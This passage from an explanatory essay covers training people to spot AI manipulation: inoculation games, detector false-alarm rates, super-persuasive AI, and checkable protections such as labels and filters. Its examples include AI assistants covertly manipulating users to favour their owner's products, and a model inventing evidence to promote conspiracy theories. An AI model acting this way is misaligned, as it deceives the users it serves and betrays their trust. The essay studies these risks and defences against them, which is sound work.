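| After it, if people are only more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| After it, if they are better at telling the difference | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

A researcher who tested people only on manipulative conversations would see the same improvement in both cases, from 60 to 80 per cent. But in the first case, people have learned nothing from the course about which conversations to suspect, and they now wrongly accuse twice as many honest assistants.

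### The dispute over a fake-news game

This happened with *inoculation*, a well-known kind of training. It shows people a weakened example of a misleading tactic and refutes it, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. In the online game Bad News, players learn the tactics by pretending to produce misinformation. Early studies reported that players became better at spotting false news.

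Stafford recounts that in 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed such studies with signal detection theory and found that players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that four teams then repeated one of the early experiments with more true tweets. The game again made people believe false tweets less, but it reduced their belief in true tweets by as much or almost as much.

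Proponents of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford thinks highly of the analysis but points out that all the data come from the proponents' research group. If their experiments share a flaw, such as fake news that is unrealistically easy to recognise, combining more of them doesn't remove it.

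The mix of test items may explain some of the disagreement. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that players rated true items as more reliable when the test contained equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. What people practise on probably matters too, because someone who studies only tricks doesn't learn how often honest writing resembles them. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that players became more discerning when the games included exercises with feedback.

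Inoculation also has to work when nobody has asked people to look for manipulation. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that trained people recognise manipulative techniques better in a direct test, but may not be better at spotting them unprompted. A customer who has passed a course on sales tactics may still not think of it while chatting about headphones.

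### Finding out that you can be fooled

People may not use their training if they think it is meant for someone more gullible. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin and colleagues taught people to recognise advertisements that misuse authority, such as by having an actor pose as an expert. The training protected people best when the researchers first showed them that such an advertisement had fooled them personally.

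Inoculation researchers call a related idea *threat*. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes it as recognizing that one's position is vulnerable to influence. More threat doesn't necessarily produce more resistance, but people may need a certain amount before they start defending themselves.

DISARM may provide some of this by accident. Its first notice also tags the chatbot's earlier replies, so people discover that it was manipulating them during exchanges that had seemed ordinary. A general warning can't show them that. Ines could read that assistants sometimes manipulate their users, agree, and assume it applies to other people.

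### When most alarms are false

If manipulation is rare, most of even a good detector's alarms will be false, as with customers' suspicions in the bookshop. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the manipulative conversations and 10 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 80 of its 1,070 alarms, or about 7 per cent, are correct.

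To be right half the time, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 honest conversations. The one in the AI Watchdog experiment was much further from this. In the group with dismissable warnings, it flagged about 87 per cent of the replies with scripted manipulation and 23 per cent of the others. About two thirds of its alarms were right, because more than a third of the replies were meant to be manipulative. If only 1 reply in 100 were, fewer than 1 alarm in 25 would be right. (The script is an imperfect standard, since the chatbot didn't always follow it.)

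People who get mostly false alarms may learn to ignore them. If they instead believe every alarm, they will come to distrust assistants that have done nothing wrong, which is worse for honest companies.

A detector can still be useful when it doesn't flag a conversation. In the example, only about 1 in 450 unflagged conversations is manipulative, compared with 1 in 100 overall. Alarms are also more reliable where manipulation is common, so it makes sense to be more suspicious of an assistant that recommends its owner's investment fund than of one that suggests a recipe.

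### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that suspicion does harm even when it is justified. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and considers it plausible that technical difficulties in training will keep such AI from being reliably truthful. People would then meet highly persuasive arguments everywhere, for false conclusions as well as true ones, and would have less reason to trust any belief they had formed by following an argument.

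This is undercutting defeat, like learning who owned Ines's fund, but on a much larger scale. Suppose Ines used to meet an argument she couldn't fault for 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Such an argument was three times as likely for a true claim, so meeting one tripled her odds that the claim was true. If AI can produce an argument she can't fault for 90 per cent of claims, true or false, meeting one should leave her odds unchanged.

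This can happen even if nobody deceives Ines. Her sister may give her a sound argument for the index fund, but if Ines can't tell whether it came from a persuasive machine, she has less reason to believe it than before. Her suspicion would be reasonable, but she would still lose one of the main ways people learn from each other. The paper also warns that such AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe.

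Distrust could also make AI less useful for correcting mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "stubbornness against persuasion" among the ways advanced AI could disrupt reasoning, and suggests that AI persuasion could undermine very useful applications even if it changes few minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whom an AI had talked out of conspiracy beliefs mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic. But the effect depended partly on trust in AI, and some of the people the AI failed to persuade complained that it wasn't trustworthy or objective. If everyone became that wary, fewer people would benefit from good evidence when an AI presents it.

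The argument depends on both of its predictions. Today's models out-persuade expert debaters, but largely by making more factual claims, which people can check. If models had to be accurate to persuade, a convincing argument would still be evidence for its conclusion. But in experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model that invented evidence promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it argued against them, which suggests that models can persuade without being accurate.

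### Trusting some sources more than others

One reply is that people can trust some arguments more than others. A shopkeeper who hears about forged banknotes keeps taking cash but checks large notes more carefully. Ines can rely less on how convincing an argument feels and more on who gains if she accepts it, whether she can check its claims, and how often the source has been right. If an adviser earns nothing from her decision and gives figures she can look up, she can still give the argument most of the weight she otherwise would.

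This reply works best when people eventually find out the truth, as they do about battery life. It works less well for a source's record, because a company can let its assistant give excellent advice on everything except its own products. Ines trusted her assistant partly because of its record, but she needed to know whether it had been right *when its owner had money at stake*.

Moral and political arguments are harder to judge because nobody can test whether a tax is fair by waiting to see what happens. People have little to go on except the arguments themselves and their opinion of whoever makes them. Selective trust also doesn't address McKenna's worry that a few companies could dominate the supply of arguments.

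Selective trust therefore reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. It also requires the same skill as detecting manipulation, applied to sources rather than messages. People who are bad at telling honest sources from dishonest ones will trust and distrust the wrong ones, as Ines did when she believed the assistant and discounted her sister. Like the informed user in the simulations, someone who correctly stops listening to a bad source still has to find a good one.

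### Protection that people can check

If Ines relied on a warning system instead of her assistant, she might have better beliefs, but she might be no better at correcting them. Her ability to correct them would depend on whether she could find out that the warning system was wrong.

| Protection | What people still do themselves | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A short general warning | Judge every argument | Remembering the warning |
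| Practice with feedback, on honest and manipulative examples | Judge every conversation | Examples that resemble what they will meet |
| Disclosure of who profits from the advice | Decide how much to discount it | The company's honesty, or a regulator |
| Labels that highlight a phrase and explain the tactic | Decide whether the label is right | A detector whose reasons they can inspect |
| A filter that silently removes suspicious messages | Nothing | The detector and whoever runs it |

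The first three let people judge for themselves, which preserves their ability to correct their own mistakes but leaves them exposed if their judgement is poor. A filter might protect such people better, but they would depend on its owner to choose what they see. If it removed honest criticism of the owner's products, they would have no easy way to find out.

Labels fall in between, and their effect depends heavily on their design. If a label highlights the suspect phrase, Ines can judge for herself whether the label is right, and over time she may learn to notice such phrases without it. A warning that doesn't show the phrase would give her nothing specific to judge, and she might stop looking for manipulation herself, as people in the month-long experiment on fake news may have done when a chatbot did the checking for them.

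It also matters who runs the detector. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept theirs separate from the chatbot so that it wouldn't share the provider's incentives. They used a model that anyone can download, partly so that a future version could run on people's own devices and keep their conversations private, though in the experiment it ran on the researchers' systems. Separation is an advantage, but the company behind a detector could have its own interests, and might train it to warn mainly about competitors.

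To find out whether labels build people's judgement or replace it, researchers could remove the labels after a few weeks and test people on new conversations, both honest and manipulative. Neither of the experiments with live warnings did this. If people who had used the labels did worse than people who had never seen them, the labels would have made them dependent, however well they worked while they were on.

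Smith and colleagues also warn that an interface that points out each manipulative message may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to the manipulator. They call this danger a "protective honeypot" and suggest that the safest response may sometimes be to leave, switch to another assistant or ask a human. They want chatbots to stop manipulating when a user objects, so that people don't have to defend themselves again with every message. Their experiment couldn't show whether the labels would have made people leave, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.
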